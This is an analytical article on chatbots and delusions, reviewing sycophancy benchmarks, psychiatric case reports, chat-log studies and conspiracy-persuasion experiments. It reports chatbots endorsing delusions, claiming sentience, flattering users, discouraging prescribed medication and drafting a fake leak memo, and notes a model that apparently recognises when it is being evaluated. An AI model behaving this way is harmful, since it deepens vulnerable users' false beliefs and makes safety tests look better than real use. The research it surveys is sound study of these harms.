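A chatbot also doesn't need private information to doubt the strangest claims. Nautilus describes a 26-year-old woman who became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself for her to unlock. ChatGPT told her, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." A more cautious chatbot could have questioned her belief without knowing anything about her brother.

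Reducing sycophancy should therefore help most with bizarre beliefs, and less with plausible ones, such as a suspicion that a colleague is plotting or a partner is having an affair. But a plausible belief can be a clinical delusion rather than an ordinary mistake. A person can have a delusion that their partner is unfaithful, and a chatbot may not be able to distinguish their messages from those of someone whose partner really is.

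### How often do current models go along with delusions?

DelusionEval gives the most detailed comparison of models. Moore and colleagues started with conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They selected 589 extracts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had shown one of the 16 behaviours they were looking for. After each user message, they gave another model the conversation so far and collected its reply. GPT-5.1 then scored the reply for that behaviour. On an earlier set of messages, this kind of automatic scoring had matched the majority verdict of human raters about 78% of the time.

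The table shows the share of replies with each behaviour. "Grand significance" means telling users that they or their ideas are enormously important. The last column covers expressions of friendship towards the user.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Grand significance | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 19.8% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
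| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024 version, now retired) | 36.7% | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| Replies in the original conversations | 85.4% | 81.8% | 57.7% |

GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in about one reply in 80, while Grok 4.20 did so in more than half. The researchers deliberately picked conversations that had gone badly, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The differences between the models are more informative. OpenAI and Google both helped fund the work, and their models had very different results.

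Claude Opus 4.7 expressed friendship about as often as GPT-4o but endorsed delusions a third as often. This suggests that the trade-off between warmth and accuracy isn't fixed, and a company can make a chatbot friendly without making it endorse whatever its user believes. GPT-5.4 hadn't become cold either, as it gave positive affirmation in 61.7% of the replies tested for it.

Progress hasn't been steady. GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies, half as often as its successor GPT-4o. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed them in 61.9%. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no significant difference to its delusion-related replies overall. Qwen's written reasoning suggests why thinking longer may not help. The model often justified going along with the user by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case, its reasoning was that it shouldn't claim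 to be scientifically sentient but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive.

The test may make models look safer than they are in an app. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on these conversations, it endorsed delusions far less often than the original replies had. Some of this drop was unavoidable because they had chosen the worst conversations, but ChatGPT may also have been using saved memories or extra instructions from OpenAI. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, another 2026 study, by Kirgis and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's replies on the website with those from the connection that software developers use, according to Moore and colleagues. Most benchmarks use the developers' connection, but most people use the website or app.

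Luke Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London found a similar ranking when they tested five models with a 116-turn conversation. They wrote it for "Lee", an invented user whose curiosity about simulation theory grows into a delusion. According to International Business Times UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*, the researchers rated only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant low-risk and high-safety. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly.

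Lee's request for help with a letter to his family shows the difference between agreeing and elaborating. Gemini wrote that his relatives were "deeply embedded in the script" and would only hear a mental breakdown, which gave Lee a new reason to distrust them. GPT-5.2 declined to write that letter and suggested one saying his thoughts had felt overwhelming and he couldn't carry them alone. Nicholls compared Grok to an improv partner who says "yes, and". Because the test used only one invented person, it shows how these models can respond but is weaker evidence of how often they respond that way.

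OpenAI also publishes its own results in *GPT-5.6* (2026), its August safety report on new ChatGPT models. The tests used long conversations with simulated users, designed to provoke bad replies. In those about mental health, 98.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with company policy, compared with 99.1% for the model it replaced. For emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, compliance fell from 98.9% to 96.1%. OpenAI considers the new model's results comparable to the old model's in both categories, but acknowledges a significant decline on self-harm, from 96.7% to 90.1%, which it says it did not see in trials with real users.

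A compliance rate of 98% still allows about two bad replies in every hundred, and heavy users can exchange hundreds of messages in a few days. The scores also measure only policy compliance, so they can't show how often ChatGPT goes along with ordinary false beliefs. For example, a reply that helped someone prepare to confront their mother about an imaginary vault would probably break no rule.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, after these tests, and neither is in DelusionEval. Testing newer models has also become harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's review of OpenAI's safety report, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves more carefully when a conversation looks like a test, its scores will be too good. Even real transcripts can look artificial, because Moore and colleagues had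 to replace people's names, and some replacements included professional titles that seemed out of place in a casual chat.

### Complaints, profits and the retreat from GPT-4o

Osler doubts that companies will soon fix the problem, even to protect their reputations, partly because of what happened with GPT-5. She told Nautilus that OpenAI had made the model, launched in August 2025, less sycophantic after that summer's reports of AI psychosis. Within weeks users were complaining that ChatGPT felt lobotomised, and OpenAI "quietly dialed it back up".

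This is Osler's interpretation, and it assumes that a friendlier ChatGPT was also more sycophantic. She expects OpenAI to reply that it can keep an agreeable tone without full sycophancy. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues give reason to doubt that, though Claude Opus 4.7's results suggest it may be possible.

Osler's broader argument is that companies have little financial reason to discourage these conversations, because people who talk to a chatbot about their lives grow attached to it and then use it for more and more things. She also says that chatbots are earning less than their makers had hoped, and that investors expect companions to be profitable. She worries that advertisers will want to place adverts in these intimate conversations, and that users will gradually stop noticing them, as they did with sponsored search results.

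OpenAI says ChatGPT can be a "supportive space" that also guides people towards friends, family or professional help. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that in 2025 the company trained the model to recognise distress, sent sensitive conversations to safer models, made crisis hotlines easier to reach and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, which drew on advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%.

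Platformer reported a more modest improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o. The experts judging the replies disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so even a company that wanted to improve its chatbot's replies would have no agreed standard to train towards. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also cites early independent analyses that found risks of harm after the update.

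OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. It says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, Digital Trends' summary of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. The non-profit lab Transluce also found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Together with GPT-5.4's score on DelusionEval, this suggests that Osler was too pessimistic about what OpenAI would do, at least for beliefs strange enough for a test to detect.

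That doesn't refute her argument about incentives. By October, OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over harm that the plaintiffs blame on GPT-4o, so it also had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT safer. But lawsuits and bad publicity follow disasters. People don't sue because a chatbot agreed that they were right in a family argument, and they may well come back. Companies may therefore eliminate the most alarming replies and leave the milder flattery alone.

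Companies have also responded differently. Nicholls argues that the gap between models shows the danger comes from "specific engineering and alignment choices", not from the technology itself. If so, a user's risk depends partly on which app they choose. Someone who finds ChatGPT too cautious can switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

### Putting friction back

Osler names better guardrails, built-in fact-checking and less sycophancy as remedies that companies might try. Guardrails, which block certain replies or redirect the conversation, help when a chatbot can recognise danger from the user's words, such as when a user describes suicide as a way out of a simulation. They help much less when a user voices a suspicion that sounds like an ordinary family problem.

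Fact-checking would have helped LLM-Otto, whose chatbot invented a museum, because a search would have shown that the museum doesn't exist. But fact-checking can't establish whether a friend's silence was an insult, because there is no published source to check.

Training a chatbot to be less sycophantic would make it more willing to disagree, but it would often have no good grounds for disagreeing about a user's private life. A chatbot that sided with the other person in a user's story half the time would be no better informed than one that never did, and it could do harm, for example by telling someone with an abusive partner that the partner probably meant well. So the best a less sycophantic chatbot can do with many such stories is leave the question open, ask for details and point out that it has heard only one side.

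Several design choices could encourage this. A chatbot could ask what the other person would say about the quarrel, or save a memory as "you told me that your sister is controlling" rather than as a fact about her. When a user asked the same question for the fifth time, it could mention that its answer was based on the same account as before. The chatbot could do all this without knowing the user's family, but researchers would need to test whether it changes users' minds or only irritates them.

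Safety features can also use the user's history to spot danger, because a message that looks harmless alone may be alarming when read with the previous week's conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, which OpenAI tested on challenging cases involving self-harm and violence. Memory can therefore help a chatbot detect that something is wrong, although it can also make the chatbot more likely to accept the user's story.

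Other measures make the chatbot less of a companion. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra should not encourage exclusive relationships or dependence in users of any age. For users under 18, it also trains the model to avoid romantic role-play and not to present itself as a substitute for relationships with people. In the test with Lee, Claude urged him to log off, as a friend might, even though a company that sells conversation has a reason to keep users talking.

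Users can also change the settings themselves. An expert mentioned in the Nautilus interview had told her chatbot to "cut the bullshit". Osler thinks such settings are worth using but doubts that they address the social appeal of chatbots. Although she writes critically about AI, she enjoys talking to Claude as a companion and doesn't want to use it like a search engine. The people who most need a chatbot to challenge them may also be the least likely to choose that setting.

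Making companion chatbots colder or more argumentative has a drawback. Osler acknowledges that they can ease loneliness and shame, and that many people have good experiences with them. Someone who has found a place to talk about something they are ashamed of may stop talking if the chatbot challenges every message. It would make sense for the chatbot to push back when a user accuses someone, plans something drastic or keeps returning to the same suspicion, and much less when they say they are nervous about tomorrow.

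### Laws on companion chatbots

California was among the first states to regulate companion chatbots directly. Its law, SB 243, passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York law requires regular reminders for adults too.

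Osler told Nautilus that she saw signs of hope in California proposals for time limits, usage flags and age restrictions, though she called them incremental. She wants rules that address both current and future products.

The reminders in these laws don't fit her argument well, because she thinks most users already know they are talking to a machine. Brosnahan and Lipińska suspect that a user who has come to believe in a hidden person may take each disclaimer as further proof. Breaks may be more useful than disclaimers, because GPT-5.4 gave worse replies when it had more of a troubled conversation to work from. Taking a break and starting a new conversation could therefore help, unless the memory feature brings the old one back.

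*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that several US states have passed laws restricting the use of AI for mental health. These laws may not protect someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night without thinking of it as treatment. Moore and colleagues report that in December 2025, 42 states demanded that AI companies protect users from sycophancy and "delusional outputs", though this demand is not itself a law.

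A legislature could turn that demand into a requirement to test every new model on conversations like those in DelusionEval and publish the results. The tests would expose a model that endorsed delusions in most of its replies. They would be much less useful for judging replies about a user's suspicions of their mother or sister, because the testers would first have to know whether the suspicions were true.

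## Do a chatbot's replies drive a delusion or only accompany it?

Rules about what a chatbot may say to a deluded user will only help if its replies affect the delusion. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot all night and leave an alarming transcript, yet the illness might have developed the same way whatever the chatbot said. In that case the chatbot was in effect a notebook where the person wrote down the delusion. Osler's contrast between a chatbot and a notebook depends on the replies making a difference.

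A chatbot's replies could drive a delusion without starting it. They might strengthen it, make it last longer, or persuade someone to refuse treatment. Chail, for example, had planned to kill the Queen before he met Sarai, but he said he gave himself up because of something Sarai had told him.

### Air looms, radios and webcams

People had delusions about machines long before chatbots. In 1810 John Haslam published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. Nielsen and Osler also mention a patient from 1885 who complained that people called "currentors" were using a special machine to put disturbing images into his head. In 2004 psychiatrists were discussing whether the experience of being a webcam was a new form of psychosis.

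*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews two centuries of delusions involving technology. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. In a more recent American group of 228 adults with psychosis, 201 had delusions, and 104 of those had one involving technology. The odds of such a delusion rose by about 15% a year between 2016 and 2024.

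Technology can feature in a delusion without helping to cause it. The air loom did not exist, and several authors in Bokhari and colleagues' review saw patients who had delusions about the internet but had never used it. The psychologist Paul Meehl similarly remarked that nobody can have a delusion about Jesuits without having heard of them. So a patient's belief that ChatGPT is a god is no evidence that ChatGPT's replies made them ill.

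Nielsen and Osler describe this as "old wine in new bottles", a phrase they borrow from a 2003 paper on schizophrenia. They also use Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. A person can imagine, remember or hallucinate the same white mouse. Similarly, people with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease can all be convinced that the neighbours are spying on them. Grouping patients by the content of their delusions may therefore put together people who need different treatment.

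Bokhari and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the historical argument. If every new machine in a delusion counts as new content for an old kind of delusion, no case could count against the theory. They suggest that researchers predict in advance which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies, but nobody has done so.

Matthews never got a reply from the air loom. Augustin and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that some patients now build delusions with a technology, not just about it. They describe a user who asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. Its reply listed supposed references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A notebook could have stored the receipt but not interpreted it. But people with paranoia have long found messages in ordinary objects, and this man might have found the same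 ones without ChatGPT.

### Heavy use as a symptom

Someone in a manic episode may sleep very little, talk constantly and feel on the verge of a great discovery. A chatbot still replies at four in the morning, when friends are asleep. A conversation of several hundred messages might therefore be a result of the illness rather than its cause, and the transcript would look much the same either way. Nielsen and Osler raise the similar possibility that people with existing vulnerabilities seek out more intense contact with chatbots.

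Nielsen and Osler suggest that many of the reported cases resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, which begins suddenly, often with no obvious trigger, and usually clears up within weeks or even days. If they are right, people who recovered after giving up a chatbot might have recovered just as quickly if they had kept using it. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since most of the reported cases came from the press and had no firm diagnosis.

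Their other argument is that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so if these programs could cause psychosis in healthy people, doctors might expect to see far more cases. The lack of obvious cases is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. Suppose, using invented rates, that 30 in every 100,000 people would have a first episode of psychosis in a given year anyway. If chatbots tripled that rate among users, psychiatrists could hardly miss the extra 60 cases. If chatbots raised it by a tenth, there would be only three extra cases per 100,000 users, which few clinics would notice. Among 800 million users, though, that would still be 24,000 people a year.

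It is also unclear whether better replies would have helped. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, point out that contradicting someone's delusion often doesn't work. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a delusion therefore doesn't prove that the person would have done better with a chatbot that objected.

### How Osler's two papers fit together

Osler's sceptical paper with Nielsen mainly objects to treating AI psychosis as a new diagnosis and to the idea that a chatbot simply causes it. It need not conflict with her earlier paper, which has "AI Psychosis" in its subtitle. Nielsen and Osler compare the term "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis". Losing a job may contribute to a breakdown, but nobody thinks it explains the breakdown on its own.

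Nielsen and Osler also worry that the label covers too much. Writers have applied it to people whose existing illness got worse, people who fell in love with a chatbot, and people who thought it put them in touch with angels. Falling in love with a product designed to encourage attachment isn't necessarily a sign of illness, and someone who fears being called psychotic may not tell a doctor or relative about it. They do see one use for the term, putting pressure on companies and politicians.

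The two papers are mostly compatible. Osler's earlier paper describes how a false belief can form and grow between a person and a chatbot, which can happen without the chatbot making a healthy person psychotic. The joint paper accepts that chatbots may aggravate existing problems, and its idea of existential drift is that they help change what feels real. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* takes a similar middle position, treating the chatbot as a source of stress that acts on an existing vulnerability.

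However, the joint paper shows more clearly that the theory of distributed delusion can't answer the causal question. If Otto's notebook can be part of his memory, a notebook can be part of a delusion too. Calling a delusion distributed implies that the chatbot was involved, but we still don't know whether different replies would have changed anything.

### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

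In a 2026 paper in *Lancet Digital Health*, Matthew Flathers and colleagues proposed four roles that an AI system can play in psychosis. The table lists them and adds a judgment about whether a notebook could fill each one.

| Role of the AI | What happens | Could a notebook fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | New symptoms appear in someone who was previously well | Hardly, though staying up for nights to write in it might do harm |
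| Amplifier | Existing symptoms get worse | To some extent, if the owner keeps rereading and adding to the entries |
| Co-author | A harmful story develops through a long exchange | No, because the owner writes everything |
| Object | The delusion is about the AI | Yes, and the air loom filled this role without existing |

A search engine can also be an amplifier by returning pages from people who hold the same belief. The co-author role is the closest to what Osler describes and the hardest for an older tool to fill.

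In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) applied the four roles to 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose medical notes indicated that using a chatbot had made their psychosis worse. The researchers classed the AI as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. The remaining case fitted none of the roles.

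This seems to count against Osler's argument, but the researchers read clinicians' notes rather than the conversations. A psychiatrist might write that ChatGPT agreed with a patient's belief that he was a prophet, which sounds like amplification. Only the transcript would show whether ChatGPT had also contributed to the content of the delusion. The researchers also gave the chatbot only one role per patient, although it might easily start as an amplifier and become a co-author.

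The three catalysts are also hard to interpret. Many more patients, 17 of the 28, were having their first psychotic episode. A first episode is the first one that doctors see, and the symptoms may have been developing for months before the patient opened ChatGPT.

Bergson and colleagues report that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4o's sycophancy might explain the timing, but more than half of the study period fell after that date, chatbot use was growing, and psychiatrists were probably becoming more likely to record it. The researchers say their study design can't establish causation.

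### A relapse in San Francisco

The closest case to a test so far is that of the 26-year-old woman who thought her dead brother had left her a digital version of himself. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, published it in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) as a case of new-onset psychosis associated with AI.

UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who became deluded after several sleepless days and heavy chatbot use. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. ChatGPT told her that the door to him hadn't locked and was waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm". Live Science reports that it also mentioned "emerging digital resurrection tools", and that its replies became more affirming during the night. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and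 deluded. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, but had never been psychotic before.

Her delusions went away after she began antipsychotic medication. Three months later they came back, and she needed another short stay in hospital. Doctors have good reason to suspect a drug if a patient's rash clears when they stop taking it and returns when they restart it. At first glance, her relapse looks like similar evidence against the chatbot.

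But she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants, which can themselves cause psychosis. Pierre and colleagues report that she had kept using the chatbot before the relapse, so her chatbot use may not have been what changed. By then she was using a newer version of ChatGPT, which she found "much harder to manipulate". If that version was more resistant, her relapse suggests that better replies weren't enough to protect her. The word "manipulate" also suggests that she was partly steering the conversation herself.

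The chat logs are still useful because they show what she read as the delusion grew. Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had validated, reinforced and encouraged her delusional thinking. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University psychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

### Drugs and a chatbot in London

A London case shows how a chatbot could matter even when something else probably caused the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms as well as liquid psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He became preoccupied with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and believed that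 his brain had been rewired and perfected.

He gave the psychiatrists a transcript. In it, ChatGPT offered some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also told him that his brain wasn't fried but "finally unboxed". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also suggested how he might brand and promote his revelations.

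Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. The patient's recovery doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed, because the hospital banned it while also giving him medication, psychological help and a chance to sleep.

The evidence about his treatment is stronger. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic, olanzapine, and when he refused it in the emergency department, he said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. He might have refused anyway, as many people in a manic episode do, and he refused it again later, when he was using chatbots less. Still, a notebook couldn't have given him medical advice. A search engine could have found him pages against olanzapine, but they wouldn't have been about his case.

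After he recovered, he gave another chatbot the same prompt, and it suggested seeing a doctor. He can't know whether he would have listened to that advice when he was ill.

### What nineteen people's chat logs contain

Case reports describe one person at a time, but for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred some of the others. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

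The researchers read samples and listed 28 things to look for, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then had a Gemini model label every message. Its labels usually matched their own in a sample of 560 messages.

Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some sign of sycophancy according to one part of the paper, and more than 80% according to another. One participant started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

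The researchers also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages.

These figures show that the chatbots made claims of their own rather than merely storing what users typed, but not that those claims changed the users. A romantic reply might keep someone talking, or people who are already in love might both receive more romantic replies and talk for longer.

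The logs also lack a comparison group. Moore and colleagues wanted to describe delusional conversations, so they reasonably left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. That means we can't learn from their study how often chatbots flatter heavy users who remain well. If GPT-4o told most of its users that their ideas were momentous, its flattery alone wouldn't explain why these 19 people became deluded.

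The users' own accounts have a similar limit. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who believed they had been through such a spiral. They can say how the chatbot's replies felt, which a transcript can't show, but they don't know what would have happened without those replies.

### Measuring influence in both directions

Mehta and colleagues used almost the same set of messages to study who was influencing whom. They labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

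They then built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The effect can run from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, or from either of them to their own later messages. For each of these four routes, the model estimates how strong the effect is at first and how quickly it fades:

remaining effect = initial strength × e^(−decay rate × number of turns)

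Strength is measured in log-odds, a scale on which adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that a message will endorse a delusion. In the table, the half-life is the number of turns the effect takes to fall by half. The fourth column shows the formula's result for a single message. The last column gives the average influence across the logs, where the effects of many messages add up.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Left after four turns | Average in the logs |
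|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

When a user says something delusional, the chatbot is very likely to do the same, but this effect is almost gone within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker and fades more slowly. Its average effect of 0.38 corresponds to nearly 50% higher odds that the user's next message will be delusional.

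The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, a pattern the researchers compare to a flywheel. This fits the finding in DelusionEval that GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies when given more of a troubled conversation. A notebook has no equivalent, because it doesn't generate new entries from old ones.

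Mehta and colleagues tested the sceptical view by removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model. The model then fitted the data much worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). So the chatbot's messages helped to predict what users would say next, even after allowing for what the users had already said.

Statisticians call this Granger causality, and it is weaker than causation in the ordinary sense. Suppose that a user hints at being a prophet, and the labelling program misses it. The chatbot responds to the hint by calling him a prophet, and he says so himself in his next message. The chatbot's reply would then appear in the model as the source of a belief that the user already had. Labelling mistakes are likely, because human raters disagreed with the program on about a third of the user messages it had flagged as delusional. The program also read the three previous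 messages before labelling each one, so a chatbot's reply could affect how it labelled the user's next message.

A worsening illness could also make the model's results misleading. If a user becomes more unwell during a sleepless night, both sides of the conversation may become stranger, and the chatbot's replies could predict the user's later messages without having caused them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such hidden causes, and that a label on a message doesn't measure how firmly someone believes it. Their results make it less plausible that a chatbot acts only as a notebook, but the data come from the same few people as the previous study, so they aren't independent confirmation.

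### When the user is also a program

Researchers can simulate the user to avoid the ethical problem of encouraging delusions in people. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025, later published in *Nature Mental Health*), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot. Each conversation began with the employee saying that coworkers had left them out of a lunch, and continued for ten turns.

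The researchers varied how paranoid the simulated employee was and gave the chatbot one of six personalities, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. They ran 300 conversations, and another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. After allowing for other factors, each extra point of paranoia in a chatbot message predicted an employee reply 0.374 points higher, and each extra point in an employee message predicted a chatbot reply 0.450 points higher.

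The simulation shows that a feedback loop can develop and that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid conversation partner. It is much weaker evidence about people, because the employee was also a language model, and language models tend to go along with whatever they read. A real employee might get annoyed with the chatbot or ask a colleague about the lunch. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking. Two of them work in British mental health clinics, where they say they have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

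Chandra and colleagues' simulation of an ideal reasoner has the same limitation. The two simulations can show that chatbots might drive beliefs in this way, but not that a chatbot drove anyone's delusion.

### Studies that could settle it

The easiest improvement would be to collect logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily but stayed well. Researchers could match these people to the deluded users by age, hours of use and chatbot model. If chatbots had endorsed both groups' odd ideas equally often, the replies would look less important, and sleep, drugs or earlier vulnerability would look more important. If chatbots had endorsed the deluded users' ideas more often, that would support a causal role for the replies, although people who are becoming ill might still prompt worse replies.

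Following people over time would help with that problem. Researchers could recruit people at risk of psychosis, record their sleep, drug use and symptoms every week, and collect their chat logs with permission. They could then see whether a chatbot endorsed a belief before it hardened or only afterwards. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

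Even a study like that would leave some doubt, and only an experiment could remove it. Mehta and colleagues say that manipulating a chatbot's behaviour for this would be unethical. They are clearly right about making a chatbot encourage delusions, but an experiment could instead try to make its replies safer. Researchers could recruit patients recovering from a first episode who already use a chatbot every day and intend to continue. They could randomly give half of them a version that asks about other explanations and suggests calling a relative, while the rest keep the ordinary one. Interviewers who didn't know which version each patient had could then measure how firmly the patients held their beliefs and how many relapsed.

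The trial would need another group, who agreed to write in a journal instead, to test Osler's contrast directly. If the journal writers did about as well as the people using the ordinary chatbot, that would support the sceptics. If they did better, researchers would still have to work out whether the cause was the chatbot's agreement or something simpler, such as sleep lost to a conversation that never ends. The results would also apply only to the chatbots in the trial. Most of the known conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired, so researchers may never be able to test how its replies affected people.

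## Do chatbots strengthen conspiracy theories or weaken them?

Researchers can't ethically strengthen a patient's delusion, but they can study how chatbots affect belief in conspiracy theories. Many people who aren't ill believe one, and there is usually published evidence against it. Osler's argument also applies to these beliefs.

In one of Osler's examples, someone convinced that an election was stolen uses a chatbot to work out how the fraud happened, who was responsible and what people would be justified in doing about it. In the other, the man with grievances against women has an AI companion that helps him build a story of victimhood, entitlement or revenge. Both examples are hypothetical, and she writes only that chatbots "could" have these effects.

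### Why details make a theory more convincing

Osler suggests that a chatbot could connect scattered pieces of "evidence" and make a conspiracy theory more coherent, and so perhaps more plausible. Suppose someone believes an election was stolen and has no reply when a friend points out that recounts confirmed the result. A chatbot could suggest that the officials who ran the recounts were part of the plot. After a few weeks of such conversations, the believer may have an answer to every objection the friend can think of.

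But a longer story is also less likely to be true, because more claims have to be true. Say the believer is 60% sure that the election was stolen. The chatbot adds that a voting-machine company did it and that state officials hid it. If each addition has an even chance of being right, given what came before, the whole story has a 15% chance of being true (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5).

People often find a story more probable when it has more detail, although an added detail can't make it more likely to be true. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a former student activist called Linda. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the story feel more probable because it fitted the description.

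A chatbot can also write the evidence that a conspiracy theory lacks. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations between ChatGPT and a trusting "seeker" played by another language model. In one about vaccines, the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT offered to draft a fictional "whistleblower memo" about old vials getting into a booster campaign. It then wrote that the memo "looks and reads like a real internal leak" and offered to add a fake official denial.

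### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

The best-known evidence suggests that chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which Americans discussed with GPT-4 Turbo a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model was instructed to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still present two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence could do little to change such beliefs.

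*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used two experiments with 2,193 American adults to investigate why the conversations worked. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A language model turned each description into a single statement, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100, before and after talking to the chatbot. Only people whose first rating was at least 50 counted, and the average first rating was just over 80.

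The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. If removing a feature made no difference, the effect didn't depend on it.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Inform only | The chatbot had instructions to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
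| Short replies | The chatbot wrote about half as much | 13.8 points |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 points |
| Open about its aim | Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| No facts | The chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 14.6 points |
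| Single message | One message about the person's theory replaced the dialogue | 11.8 points |
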